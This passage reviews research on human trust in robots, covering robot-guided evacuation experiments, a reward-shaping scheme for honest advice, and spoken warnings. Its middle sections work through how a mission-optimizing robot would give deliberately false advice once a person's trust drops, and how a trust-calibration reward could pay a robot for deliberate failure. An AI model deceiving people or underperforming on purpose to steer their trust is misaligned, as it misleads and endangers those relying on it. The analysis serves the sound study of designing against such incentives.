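The groups are too small to rule out a modest effect of the earlier mistake. The 95% confidence interval for the 27 of 29 is about 77% to 99%, which clearly excludes a drop of half like the one in the virtual emergency. Wagner and colleagues add that people accepted the robot's guidance even when an experimenter had told them it was broken. Mistakes during the evacuation itself had more effect. CBS News reported that participants then began to question the robot, though some still obeyed.

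It is less clear that these people trusted the robot. When the researchers asked, 81% said following it meant they trusted it, but they may have inferred this from what they had just done. Many hadn't noticed the exit sign. Others thought the smoke was part of the experiment or didn't feel in danger. Someone who sees only one way out has no safe alternative to reject, so her decision doesn't meet Wagner's conditions for trust. The Georgia Tech Research Institute suggested that the robot had become an authority figure under time pressure. Most of the volunteers were college students, who may also be used to following instructions in experiments.

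Wagner and colleagues describe another study in which a robot asked to enter a locked dormitory. Groups let it in about 70% of the time, and individuals let it in about 80% of the time when it was disguised as a food delivery robot. Of the 15 people who thought it might be carrying a bomb, 13 still let it in. A high estimate of the robot's reliability would not easily explain this behaviour.

Later work returned to simulation. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) placed people in a virtual emergency where the crowd moved one way and the robot directed them another. *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (Wagner, 2024) still reported that people tend to rely on robots when they shouldn't. Both papers come from the same research group as the 2016 experiment. An independent repetition in a real building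 would be more useful than further simulations, because the physical and virtual results disagree sharply.

The disagreement is a serious problem for any planner that uses failures to manage trust. A model fitted to the virtual emergency would predict that one bad performance halves the number of followers. A robot using this model in the smoky hallway would predict that people would look for another exit, when nearly all of them kept following it.

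### Paying the robot for honest advice

Guo and colleagues tried to remove the incentive for manipulation by changing the robot's reward. In their simulated search mission, a robot enters each site first and advises the person whether to put on heavy protective gear. The simulated person follows the advice with a probability equal to her average trust, and otherwise does the opposite.

Suppose the robot estimates a 6% chance of a threat. Under the published loss values, entering without gear has an expected loss of 12.2, and entering with it has an expected loss of 50.7 because putting it on takes so long. If the person's trust is 0.3, honest advice to leave the gear off gives an expected loss of 39.1. Advising her to wear it lowers that to 23.8, because she will probably do the opposite. A robot that optimizes only for the mission therefore gives false advice once trust falls below about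 one half.

Guo and colleagues add a second reward for each round:

γΦ(new trust state) − Φ(old trust state)

The function Φ assigns a value to each state of trust, and γ is the factor by which the robot discounts each later round. Adding such a bonus is called reward shaping. Summing the discounted bonuses over N rounds cancels the intermediate values of Φ and leaves γ^N Φ(final state) − Φ(first state). By limiting how much Φ can vary across final states, a designer can guarantee that the robot gives up no more than a chosen amount ε of mission reward.

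Φ is proportional to α, the count of good experiences in the Beta model, so each correct recommendation adds exactly ε/N to the robot's discounted total, whatever the person's level of trust. The designer could create the same incentive by giving the robot a fixed bonus for each correct recommendation, without including trust in the reward.

With ten sites and an ε of 30, the bonus is 3 per correct recommendation. A robot that considered only the first site would advise honestly if trust was above 0.47, or above 0.16 with an ε of 300. In the published simulations, the robot also advises honestly in more states of trust as ε grows. The simulations don't show that real people need this protection. Someone who distrusts a robot is more likely to use her own judgement than to do the reverse of whatever it recommends, and false advice would then gain the robot much less.

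This reward encourages higher trust, which is undesirable when people already trust the robot too much. Guo and colleagues also outline a version for trust calibration, which means matching trust to what the robot can do. It gives the robot a bonus whenever trust moves towards a chosen target. They didn't simulate this version, and it has a flaw when combined with their trust model, in which only bad performance can lower average trust. A robot whose partner trusted it too much would earn the bonus by giving bad advice. To avoid rewarding deliberate failure, the designer would need to give the robot an honest way to lower trust, such as a warning, and include its effect in the model.

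### Warnings and stated uncertainty

Webb and Hunt's proposal for trust dampening relies on such warnings, but Chen and colleagues doubt that warnings are enough. They point out that Tesla tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and that drivers may ignore this after thousands of miles without trouble. Chen and colleagues offer this as an illustration, without data.

Their own formula suggests that even a partly believed warning could be very effective. Suppose a person thinks the robot has a 0.9 chance of lifting the glass, and the robot tells her that the true figure is 0.1. If she ignores the warning, the probability that she doesn't step in is 0.86. If she gives the robot's figure and her own equal weight, her belief becomes 0.5 and that probability falls to 0.05. Giving the warning a weight of only 19% would make her more likely to step in than not. Unlike dropping bottles, giving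 a warning loses no points and doesn't deceive anyone.

These experiments don't show whether people give a warning that much weight, because none of them had a robot state its chance of success. Li and Zhang's robots could report how likely a danger was, but their study combined this with several other changes. In the evacuation research, telling people that the robot was broken didn't stop them from following it, which is direct evidence against relying on a general warning in an emergency.

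Nayyar and colleagues also found that explanations made people more likely to follow the robot even when the explanations contained no useful information. A robot that explains its doubts might therefore make people more likely to follow it simply by talking. To test this, an experiment would need to compare a robot that states its real uncertainty with one that gives an equally long but empty message, and measure whether people rely on the first robot less when it is more likely to be wrong.

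Until someone runs that test, a robot in a smoky hallway shouldn't rely on a spoken warning to correct people's trust. If the robot is uncertain about its route, it would be safer for it to stop leading people and direct them to the marked exit.
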